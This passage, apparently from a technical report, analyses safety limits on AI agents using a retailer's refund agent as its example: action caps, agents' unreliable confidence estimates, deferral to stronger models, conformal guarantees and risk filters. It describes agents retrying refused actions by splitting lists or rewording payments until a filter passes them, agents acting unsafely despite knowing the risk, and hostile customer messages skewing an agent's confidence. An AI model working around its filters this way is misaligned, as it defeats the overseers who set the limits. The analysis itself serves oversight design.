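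Limits on irreversible actions can reduce this cost. If the payment system holds each refund for 24 hours before the money leaves, the retailer can cancel any mistaken refund it finds in that time. The agent can then handle more refunds, provided somebody checks for errors during the delay.

The refund cap does not limit other kinds of harm. An email with the customer list attached uses none of the $5,000, so the cap would not stop the agent from sending it. The retailer needs a separate restriction, such as blocking attachments and letting the agent email only the customer whose request it is handling.

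Caps can also miss harms, because somebody has to think of email as a way to do harm before restricting it. But they require less foresight than an estimator. A restriction on email covers leaks, threats and false recall notices to strangers even if nobody thought of all three, while an estimator needs some account of each one to predict its probability.

### Whether to rely on caps alone

Taleb makes the strongest case for giving up on the estimates. He distinguishes decisions that depend only on whether something happens from decisions that depend on how large it is. He also distinguishes thin-tailed quantities, such as body weight, from those that a single extreme case can dominate, such as wealth. The "fourth quadrant" of his title contains decisions where size matters and one extreme case can dominate the total. For these he advises, "Do not base your decisions on statistically based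 claims." He proposes "clipping tails" instead, which means changing the exposure so that no single event can be so large, as a cap does.

Taleb argues that rarer events take more data to measure. An event that happens once in 1,000 days takes perhaps 3,000 days of data, and one that happens once in 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more. Where data run out, people have to rely on theory, and many theories fit the same past but disagree about extremes. Taleb also estimated the parameter that sets how heavy the tail is, using more than 40,000 samples of economic data. A change in the parameter smaller than the average error of these estimates could multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten.

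Taleb also argues that a bad estimate can be worse than none, because people take more risk when they have a number, even if they know it is unreliable. People don't need a number to be cautious, just as they don't need evidence that water is poisonous before deciding not to drink it. He published the essay in September 2008, during the banking crisis, but he had held the view for years. In *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), he wanted banks to suspend Value-at-Risk as it then existed, calling it "potentially dangerous malpractice".

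That article was a reply to Philippe Jorion, whom Taleb described as perhaps the most credible defender of Value-at-Risk. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, accepts that Value-at-Risk figures contain estimation error and shows how to measure and reduce it, but still considers them "an indispensable tool to control financial risks". According to Taleb, they agreed on many core points, but Jorion wanted to supplement Value-at-Risk with other methods.

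Knight also gives a reason to keep estimates where events are frequent. A champagne producer knows roughly what share of its bottles will burst, so it treats the loss as a fixed cost. Errors in ordinary refunds are similar, and a retailer that relied on a $5,000 cap alone would spend $4,375 a day reviewing the other 875 refunds to avoid an average loss of about $700.

Taleb accepts statistical methods outside the fourth quadrant, so his argument is weaker against this use of estimates than his language suggests. Ordinary refunds are outside it, since each error costs about $40 and the retailer sees a thousand outcomes a day. A data leak is much closer to the fourth quadrant, because it might expose ten customers or all of them, and the retailer may have no past leaks from which to estimate the damage. Bulk refunds fall in between, because the largest loss is known but its probability is not.

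The retailer can also combine the two methods by setting the cap according to how much it could afford to lose in a day, which doesn't require a probability, and using the estimator to choose which refunds to pay within it. If the estimator ranks refunds well, the 125 that go through without review will contain few errors. With the worst possible ranking, they will include all of the day's wrong refunds, which on an average day means about 20 errors and a loss of $800. Even on a far worse day, the cap limits the loss to $5,000.

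## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own failures

If a retailer uses an estimator to decide which refunds go through without review, the estimator needs to rank wrong refunds as riskier than correct ones. The easiest estimate to obtain is the agent's own stated confidence. Researchers have compared this confidence with agents' results in several experiments, mostly on programming tasks, where automated tests show whether the work is correct. The agents were usually overconfident, and many gave their successes higher confidence than their failures only slightly more often than chance.

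### Estimates before and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of about 107 lines of code across four files. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the probability of success.

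Before the work, this second agent could read the problem and the existing code but couldn't run anything. After the work, it could also read the proposed change, or patch. In one version, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate. A patch awaiting acceptance is much like a refund awaiting payment, so the estimates made after the work are closest to what an action limit would use.

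| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

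GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of these tasks, and forecasting a 35% chance of success every time would have been more accurate than the model's own estimates. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. The constant forecast would score 0.23, while GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the work scored 0.40. The other two models also did worse than a constant forecast.

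In all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, even though the estimator had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the estimator more confident. On one task, the estimator initially gave the agent a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

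With only 100 tasks, the experiment can't establish that estimates made before the work are better than those made after it, or even that the later ones are better than random guessing. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their average estimated chance of success by 12 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for solved tasks (11 points) and failed ones (12 points), so the instruction did not make it better at telling them apart. The other two models' estimates fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. That pattern would indicate better failure prediction, but neither difference was statistically significant.

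Asking several models would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether success was more likely than failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Why rescaling doesn't improve the ranking

Kaddour and colleagues also rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the work, which cut its expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. They used Platt scaling, which converts each score *s* into the probability

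1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*)),

with *a* and *b* chosen to fit known outcomes. As long as *a* is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability. The tasks therefore stay in the same order, and the AUROC doesn't change.

If the scores carry little information about the outcomes, the best-fitting curve is almost flat, and every task gets a probability close to the average of 35%. The AUROC was only 0.58, so this is probably roughly what happened. Kaddour and colleagues also don't say whether they fitted the curve to the same tasks they tested it on. Doing so would make the result look better than it should.

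Lin and colleagues found an extreme case on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After every step, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, estimated its chance of finishing the chore. The AUROC was 0.293, so its estimates were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Lin and colleagues then rescaled the estimates with a method that could raise or lower them but couldn't reverse their order, and the best fit assigned about 11% to every step. The calibration error fell below 0.001, the lowest of the four estimators they compared, but the AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance.

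Recalibration can work with few labelled runs. In another of their experiments, which had 300 runs, recalibrating on 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and using 200 nearly always did. Recalibration did not improve the ranking, however many labelled runs were used.

### What weak ranking does to a limit

Suppose an agent succeeds at 35% of tasks and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.62, as GPT-5.2-Codex's did before it attempted the tasks. Assume that the confidence scores for failures and successes follow two normal curves of equal width. The AUROC then equals Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a *d* of only 0.43.

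A threshold that blocks 90% of failures must be 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the failures. This is 0.85 standard deviations above the centre of the successes, so only about 20% of successes get through. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent would escalate 866 and carry out 134, of which 69 would succeed and 65, nearly half, would fail.

The same ranking is even less useful for the retailer's ordinary refunds, of which 2% are wrong. Even if the retailer rescaled the scores perfectly, under the same normal model the estimated risk would exceed the 12.5% limit for only about one refund in 750,000, or one every two years. The retailer would still lose $800 a day, the same as with no limit. If the AUROC were 0.9, the rule would escalate about 32 refunds a day, nine of them wrong, and the combined cost of errors and reviews would fall to about $610 a day.

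Bulk refunds have the opposite problem. If one in a thousand is wrong, the average risk is ten times the 0.01% limit, and a weak estimator would almost never put a refund's risk below that limit. In both cases the outcome depends almost entirely on the average error rate rather than the agent's confidence.

### Reasonable decisions from inflated estimates

An agent might also fail to act on its own estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) assessed the quality of estimates and decisions separately in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

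In a first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. The instructions warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a costly mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at judging which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at this judgment, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

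Each model was then offered nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python task. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct solution or lose $1 for a wrong one. It saw the result before the next offer. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its own successes and failures perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

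All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, but some became much more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to make almost nothing. The models that improved ranked tasks only slightly better than before, so most of their gains came from setting a stricter threshold. (The contracts used only tasks that every model in the original group had solved or every one had failed, which probably made the ranking easier than usual.)

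The models' decisions were sensible given their estimates of success. For each level of winnings, Barkan and colleagues found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. They also matched the behaviour of someone who prefers more money to less and dislikes risk. But the estimates were too high. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task but estimates 70%, accepting the contract is reasonable given the estimate but loses 20 cents on average.

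The models gave their probability and then their decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent than they would otherwise have been.

An action limit that moves the decision from the model to a fixed rule doesn't solve much by itself, because the rule would use the same inflated estimates. A stricter threshold can compensate for the inflation, as it did for Sonnet 3.5, if the estimates rank the actions reasonably well.

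### Confidence during a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it works and learns more about a task. They ran ten models on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every tool call. Only four of the ten were significantly better at ranking their runs by likelihood of success after finishing than after the first step. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

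The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting value because they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail.

Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through a run and 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. The drop was no larger for failures than for successes, so an operator who stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs as readily as failing ones. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues also told the estimator to consider signs of confusion, which may have lowered its estimates.

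Lin and colleagues tested four combinations of model and task and found overconfidence late in the run in all four. In one combination, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. Its confidence estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Rescaling all the estimates together reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the errors at the late steps. Late errors are the most harmful ones in a bulk refund, because the payment comes near the end.

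Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly than Qwen (72% compared with 66%) but was not better calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step.

ALFWorld also makes it possible to examine the moment of a mistake, because an expert planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. Llama-3.1-8B and another small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, usually took their first step away from the goal in the first third or so of the run. On average, they gave that step an 84% and 86% chance of being right, respectively. The agents got back to where they had been in about six runs out of ten, but only 8% and 10% of the runs with an error ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute these low success rates to the steps the agents had used up recovering.

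### How run length can pass for insight

One way to score a whole run is to multiply the confidences the agent stated at each step. The product can predict failure very well even if those confidences contain no information.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, replaced GPT-5.1's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 and found that they predicted failure on ALFWorld about as well. Products of the random numbers had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on which of three prompts the agent was given, while products of the real confidences had 0.90 to 0.96. Dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99.

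Multiplying numbers below 1 gives a smaller result the more of them there are. If an agent states 95% at every step, the product is 60% after 10 steps and 8% after 50. On ALFWorld, agents that succeed finish early and agents that fail carry on for much longer, so the product separates the two even when every stated confidence is the same. (Matsnev's formula takes a root that would largely cancel the effect of length, but his random-number results fit a plain product much better.)

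The real confidences did improve on random ones on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where multiplying the real confidences together gave scores of 0.78 to 0.88, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the random ones. On simulated copies of 11 real websites, run length was of little use for predicting failure, and the real confidences scored only 0.46 to 0.66.

A score that depends on the final length also can't be used to stop an agent partway through a task, because the final length is known only once the agent finishes. In the HotpotQA experiment, Qwen answered 77% of questions correctly when it finished in three steps and 13% when it took all six. A forecast that used the final length looked clearly better than one that didn't.

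Lin and colleagues recommend comparing stated confidence with the number of steps taken so far. On ALFWorld, the step count predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the model's own estimates of success. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, the model's confidence was the better predictor because the runs were all too short for the step count to be useful. A retailer would have to make this comparison on its own tasks. If a bulk refund usually reaches the payment step after 20 steps and one takes 45, the payment may deserve a check, but a simple step counter can detect this without the model's confidence estimate.

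Shuffled data can serve the same purpose as random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. They repeated each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns. They then did the same with every column shuffled, so that there was nothing left to find.

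For six of the datasets, a single run might have supported a positive conclusion, but the full set of runs did not. In one of these, the agent's answers on the real data leaned towards "yes", with an average of 56, but overlapped substantially with its answers on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues also found that the agent's reported confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

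The retailer could run a similar check by swapping the complaints attached to different refunds. If the estimated risks stay about the same, they can't depend on whether the refund fits the complaint.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

These experiments mostly concern whether the agent completes its task. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied risky actions instead, such as deleting a user's files without checking whether they matter. They used ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools that an agent uses, and collected 328 runs in which agents had done something risky. From each run they made three tests:

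- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short, abstract description of the situation and the action, and has to say whether it is risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the actual record of the run and answers the same question.
- **Execution:** the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action, and has to continue safely.

The models passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests, 78% of the identification tests on average, and 13% of the execution tests. More capable models did not have a noticeably smaller gap between identifying risks and avoiding them.

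The gap is probably real, but the figures overstate how well the models identify risks and how unsafely they usually act. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. The execution tests began from situations where agents had already gone wrong, and an agent passed only if another language model gave it the highest rating on a four-level safety scale.

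Tang and colleagues used the gap to design a verifier. For each proposed action, one component rewrites the run as an abstract description, the form that models judge best, and a second copy of the model then reviews the action. If the verifier finds a risk, the agent must propose another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution tests was 14% with ordinary instructions, 45% with safety guidelines added to the instructions, and 69% with the verifier.

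This is a good argument for asking about risk separately instead of relying on the acting agent to hold back. However, much of the improvement came from the guidelines alone, and nearly a third of the actions still did not pass with the verifier. Because all the situations were risky, the pass rates don't show how many harmless actions the verifier would block.

The models are from 2023 to early 2025, so the pass rates may be out of date. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers did most of their safety training on conversations and little on agent tasks. If developers have since done more of it on agent tasks, newer models could do much better on the execution tests.

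### Training models to state better probabilities

Rescaling adjusts the model's confidence estimates after it has produced them. Training could in principle also change which actions the model is confident about, and so improve the ranking. Kaddour and colleagues propose training estimators on records of agents' work, but point out that finding out which runs succeeded is expensive outside programming.

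Matsnev considers training more promising than better prompts. In his experiments, prompting agents for more uncertainty estimates reduced their average success rate from 28.6% to 27.0%, which he attributes to the model dividing its reasoning between the task and the estimates. He cites work on agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which training produced better-calibrated confidence than prompting did. In another project he cites, training raised a small model's accuracy at seeking clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. That skill is useful when instructions are ambiguous, but it doesn't require the model to state accurate probabilities.

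A simple way to train for calibration is to subtract the Brier score from the model's reward. If the true chance of success is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected penalty is

*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model can reduce only the second term, by stating the true probability. A model that succeeds 35% of the time and states 73% receives an extra penalty of 0.144, so training has a strong effect on it. Most of this penalty disappears if the model learns to state 35% every time, which improves calibration but not ranking. To reduce the penalty further, it has to learn which tasks it will fail.

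The squared-error penalty for underestimating a rare harm is tiny on average. If a bulk refund has a 0.01% risk and the model estimates zero, the expected extra penalty is 0.0001², or one in 100 million. A logarithmic penalty would be much larger for an estimate of zero, but the model would still need examples of wrong bulk refunds to learn which ones are risky.

Lin and colleagues warn that a model trained with uncertainty as a signal may learn to report less of it without resolving the cause.

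### Common failures and rare ones

The agents in these experiments typically failed at tens of per cent of their tasks, whereas the retailer's limit for wrong bulk refunds is one in 10,000. Even with 65 failures in 100 tasks, the interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was about 0.25 wide. At a rate of one in 10,000, the retailer would have to process 650,000 bulk refunds to observe 65 wrong ones, which would take 6,250 years.

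The 38-point overconfidence can't carry over directly to an agent that is right 99.99% of the time, because that agent can overstate its success rate by at most 0.01 points. But if it states 99.999%, it understates its risk of failure tenfold, which matters just as much when the limit is 0.01%. An agent that answers in whole percentages can't distinguish 99.99% from 99.999%.

The ranking might be more or less accurate for rare failures. Many of the programming tasks were too hard for the models, and a model may partly recognise difficulty in advance. A wrong bulk refund is more likely to come from a detail the agent doesn't notice, such as a mistyped batch number in a recall notice, so its confidence would be as high as usual. But some rare failures come with an obvious warning, such as a notice in an unfamiliar format. Experiments in which agents fail at a third of their tasks or more contain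 too few rare failures of either kind to measure the difference.

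## Experiments in which a limit decides whether the agent acts

A weak estimate can still be useful if a limit based on it stops enough bad actions and lets most good ones through. To test this, researchers have to let the limit control what the agent does. An early example is KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, which asked a person for help when its language model was uncertain. It relied on conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to pick a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The robot can act if the set contains one action and ask for help if it contains several.

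*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) notes two drawbacks of KnowNo. The model has to score every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, and a person has to be available to answer.

### Passing uncertain steps to a stronger model

In ReDAct, the agent defers to a larger model instead of a person. A small model proposes each action, and the agent computes a score, based on perplexity, for how improbable the proposal's tokens were on average under that model. If the score is above a threshold, the large model chooses the action instead. On household chores in ALFWorld, the score had an AUROC of 0.68 for detecting bad steps, as labeled by GPT-5.2.

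Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold so that the agent would call the large model about five times per run. The threshold therefore controls cost and guarantees nothing about errors. In 400 test runs, the small model chose about 85% of the actions. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and Qwen3-480B as the large one, the results were:

| Who chooses the actions | Chores completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
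| Small model only | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Small model, with random steps passed on | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Small model, with uncertain steps passed on | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Large model only | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Most of the improvement came from calling the large model at all, since random calls gave 7.7 of the 10.7 extra points. The remaining three points are within the margin of error, although calls based on perplexity beat random calls in every pair of models tested. On ALFWorld, the calls came mostly late in a run, when the small model was already doing badly, which may be too late if an earlier action can't be undone.

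In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (July 2026), Farzaneh and Simeone calibrated this kind of deferral with Learn then Test. They treated each whole run as one case and collected the calibration runs with deferral switched on, because the large model's actions change the situations the small model faces later. A second threshold stops the small model's reasoning once its intended action has settled.

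The experiments required 90% confidence that the average reward would exceed a floor and that the agent would defer on at most 70% of its steps. A heuristic version, included for comparison, deferred whenever perplexity exceeded its median in the training data. On multi-step questions and simulated household tasks, only the calibrated versions met both requirements on average. On programming problems, a version calibrated for reward alone deferred on too many steps. The full method met both requirements with less than half as many deferrals and 64% less reasoning.

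Farzaneh and Simeone suspect that long reasoning makes the small model overconfident in bad actions, so it defers too rarely. On the household tasks, the version with full reasoning earned less than the one that stopped early.

The guarantee is only as demanding as the minimum success rate it sets, which was 69% for programming, 52% for household tasks and 22% for the multi-step questions. An agent can therefore fail 78% of the multi-step questions and still meet the guarantee. If no pair of thresholds passes the tests, the small model acts alone at every step. That default saves calls to the large model, but it would be wrong for bulk refunds, where a retailer without a valid threshold should send every refund to a person.

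### Harmful actions on a phone

CORA, Feng and colleagues' system for agents that operate phones, limits harm rather than failure. A trained model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen and the proposed tap, swipe or text, and gives the action a risk score from 0 to 1. Conformal risk control then sets the threshold for this score, which bounds harm per proposed action rather than per executed action.

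Feng and colleagues compared the calibrated threshold with fixed ones on 1,075 held-out steps, with a target of 5%. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Threshold | Actions executed | Harmful actions executed | Harm per proposed action | Harm per executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, fixed | 922 | 6 | 0.56% | 0.65% |
| 0.9, fixed | 957 | 20 | 1.86% | 2.09% |
| 0.952, calibrated | 967 | 26 | 2.42% | 2.69% |

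All three thresholds met the target. With the calibrated threshold, the agent executed ten more actions than with the fixed threshold of 0.9, and six of those ten were harmful. Avoiding ten reviews justifies six harmful actions only if a harmful action is less than 1.7 times as bad as a review. Conformal risk control selects the loosest threshold that meets the target, so if the target is too lenient, it can do worse than a cautiously guessed threshold.

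Blocked actions go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which can abort, ask the user to confirm or tell the agent to reconsider. In a test that included this model and used the same calibrated threshold, the agent executed 93.3% of actions and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the target. If these were the same 1,075 steps, the second stage released about 36 more actions, about 35 of which were harmful. The bound covers only actions that pass the threshold, so an operator also has to count harm from actions that the limit blocks but something else later allows.

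Feng and colleagues also compared CORA with other systems on a benchmark they wrote, which has 150 harmful phone tasks. CORA executed 79.8% of steps. Harmful executions made up a slightly larger share of proposed steps for CORA than for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the limit (4.37% compared with 3.58%), but a smaller share of executed steps (5.34% compared with 6.42%).

The other comparisons are hard to trust. For GPT-5, Gemini 3 and a keyword filter, the published harm rate is lower per executed action than per proposed action. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, because an agent can't execute more actions than it proposes. The keyword filter also appears to raise AutoGLM's harm rate from 3.58% to 24.37%, although it only blocks actions.

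How much harmless work CORA blocked depended heavily on the dataset. On 150 harmless tasks written to match the harmful ones, it interrupted only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, an existing benchmark, it caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

### A bound that holds at every moment

If a retailer checks its agent's error rate every evening with an ordinary 95% test, the test has hundreds of chances a year to be wrong. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) designed a limit that accounts for constant checking. It is meant for organisations such as a hospital whose contract caps errors at 5% of the answers its assistant releases.

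The estimate is the agreement among five sampled answers, converted to a calibrated score with labelled cases. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method keeps a running bet that the answers released at that threshold are wrong less often than the target α. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and every answer that the threshold would release multiplies the stake by

1 − λ × (error − α),

where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ is the size of the bet. With α at 5% and λ at 0.5, a right answer multiplies the stake by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525.

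If the true error rate is 5% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 0.1%, by the same argument as for the share price in the Bayesian proof. A large stake is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe, no matter how often anyone checks the stake. The system uses the loosest threshold whose stake has grown large enough, and releases nothing until a threshold qualifies.

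The theorem bounds the share of released answers that are wrong, which is the error rate per executed action. With high probability, this share never exceeds the target plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The proof allows the model to change between rounds but assumes that the change is limited and that stricter thresholds never have higher error rates.

An automatic checker must mark every answer right or wrong, including the ones withheld, or the bets could never start. The method is therefore useful only when the checker's result arrives too late to block the answer, because an operator who had it in time could withhold every wrong answer.

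Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, with target error rates between 5% and 25%. The models got between 5% and 34% of the questions wrong. The method released 53% of answers on average, and between 2.6% and 20.3% of the released answers were wrong, depending on the set. Its error rate stayed at or below the target in every run, while a fixed threshold exceeded the target every time.

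In another experiment, the models continued to train on new answers between rounds. Four of the tests give the clearest picture of what a guarantee costs in blocked work:

| Method | Tests with no run above the target | Lowest share of answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 4 of 4 | 52.0% |
| Learn then Test | 4 of 4 | 14.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 4 | 2.8% |
| Fixed threshold | 2 of 4 | 66.1% |
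| No limit | 0 of 4 | 100% |

The fixed threshold released more than any of these three calibrated methods, but it failed two of the four tests. Among the methods that passed all four, the amount of work the model could do varied widely.

Khosravi and Huo also put the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders. Their method stayed within the target every time but released no answers in nine of them. Their conclusion that it stays within the target and keeps releasing answers in every test is wrong for those nine.

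The method is also far too slow for bulk refunds. With a 0.01% target, 15 thresholds and a 5% allowed error, its rule for sizing the bets would need about 620 million bulk refunds without a mistake before it allowed one. The largest permitted bet would reduce this to about 124,000, which would still take nearly 1,200 years.

### Letting the model apply the rule

An operator could also tell the model what errors and escalations cost and let it decide whether to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. The model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or escalated. As the uncertainty estimate, the instructions gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases.

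In some runs, the instructions also stated that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. The model should then escalate whenever the accuracy is below 75%. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
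| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs made almost no difference unless it could also reason at length. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one in eight cases.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen on worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model made the right choice in essentially every case, even on a type of decision absent from its training data. But when they removed the stated accuracy, it made up its own figures and was right only about 84% of the time. A line of ordinary code could do the same calculation without training, but the operator would still lack a reliable estimate of the error rate.

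The models estimated their own accuracy poorly. When they were not told their accuracy, they acted as if they were more accurate than they were in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some comments it had to moderate.

A limit can also make an agent more consistent without making it more accurate. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* tested a limit on 300 synthetic credit applications, which the researchers altered in ways ranging from slight to adversarial. The system sent an application to a person when the model's stated uncertainty crossed a threshold of 0.5. Decisions flipped 69% less often than with heuristic rules that sent a similar share of applications to review.

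This is useful to a lender that wants to treat similar applicants alike. But the flip rate doesn't measure errors or harm, so an agent that approved every bad loan would have a flip rate of zero. The researchers say they aim for a controllable handover to people rather than calibrated uncertainty.

### Agents that try again

Most of these limits judge each proposal once, but an agent that is refused can propose something else. If a filter misses a fraction *m* of harmful proposals and the agent makes *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

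1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If a filter misses 5% of harmful proposals and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the filter could miss only about 0.26% of harmful proposals.

The attempts may not be independent. If the agent proposes the same action each time and the filter always gives it the same score, the chance stays at 5%. If the agent learns from each refusal, the chance can be higher than 64%.

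The agent doesn't need to intend any harm. If it has misread a recall notice and believes that 1,000 extra customers are owed money, it may respond to a refusal by splitting the list, rewording the reason for the payment or changing the amounts, because it is still trying to finish the task. Each new version is another chance for the filter to approve the payments by mistake.

Retries can also be useful, and some safeguards depend on them, including CORA's Diagnostician and the verifier by Tang and colleagues. The retailer could allow retries for ordinary refunds but refer bulk refunds to a person after the first refusal. Where it allows retries, it should calibrate the threshold on whole tasks in which the agent can retry.

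### Choosing the action that looks safest

An agent might instead generate several actions and execute the one with the lowest estimated risk. This favours actions whose risk the estimator has underestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

Suppose the agent considers ten ways to settle a complaint, each with a true risk of 15%. Its estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of three percentage points. Any one estimate has a 20% chance of falling below the retailer's 12.5% limit, but the lowest of the ten has a 90% chance and averages 10.4%. The agent will therefore usually act without review, even though the expected loss of $6 exceeds the $5 cost of a review.

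This example is a worst case because all ten options are equally risky, so choosing between them doesn't reduce the risk. If the true risks also varied, with the same standard deviation as the errors, choosing the option with the lowest estimate would reduce the risk by about half as much as it appears to.

One remedy is to score the chosen action again with a second estimator that makes different mistakes, since a second run of the same model may repeat the first one's error. Another remedy is to calibrate the threshold on past actions that the agent selected in the same way, from the same number of options. The labelled cases then include the effect of the selection, but the retailer has to recalibrate if the agent starts considering 100 options instead of ten.

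### Hostile inputs

Calibration on past cases assumes that the next case comes from the same source. Suppose one request in a million from ordinary customers leads to serious harm. If one customer in 1,000 is hostile and succeeds 5% of the time, hostile customers add 50 harmful requests per million, so the overall rate is about 50 times the benign one. A test on millions of ordinary requests could measure the benign rate very accurately without detecting any of the harm from hostile customers.

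If each hostile customer can make 20 independent attempts, 64% of these customers succeed at least once. About 640 in every million customers (0.064%) then cause harm, which is more than six times the retailer's limit for bulk refunds.

Reweighting past cases can correct for some changes. For example, CORA has an option that gives more weight to apps that people use more often after deployment than in the calibration data. But reweighting can't correct for attacks that don't appear in the data, and attackers have a reason to look for them.

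If a language model reads a hostile customer message before it reports its confidence, the message can influence both the action it proposes and the confidence it reports. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, list defences against such manipulation as future work. They suggest using separate models to plan an action and to assess its risk, which helps less if both models read the same hostile text.

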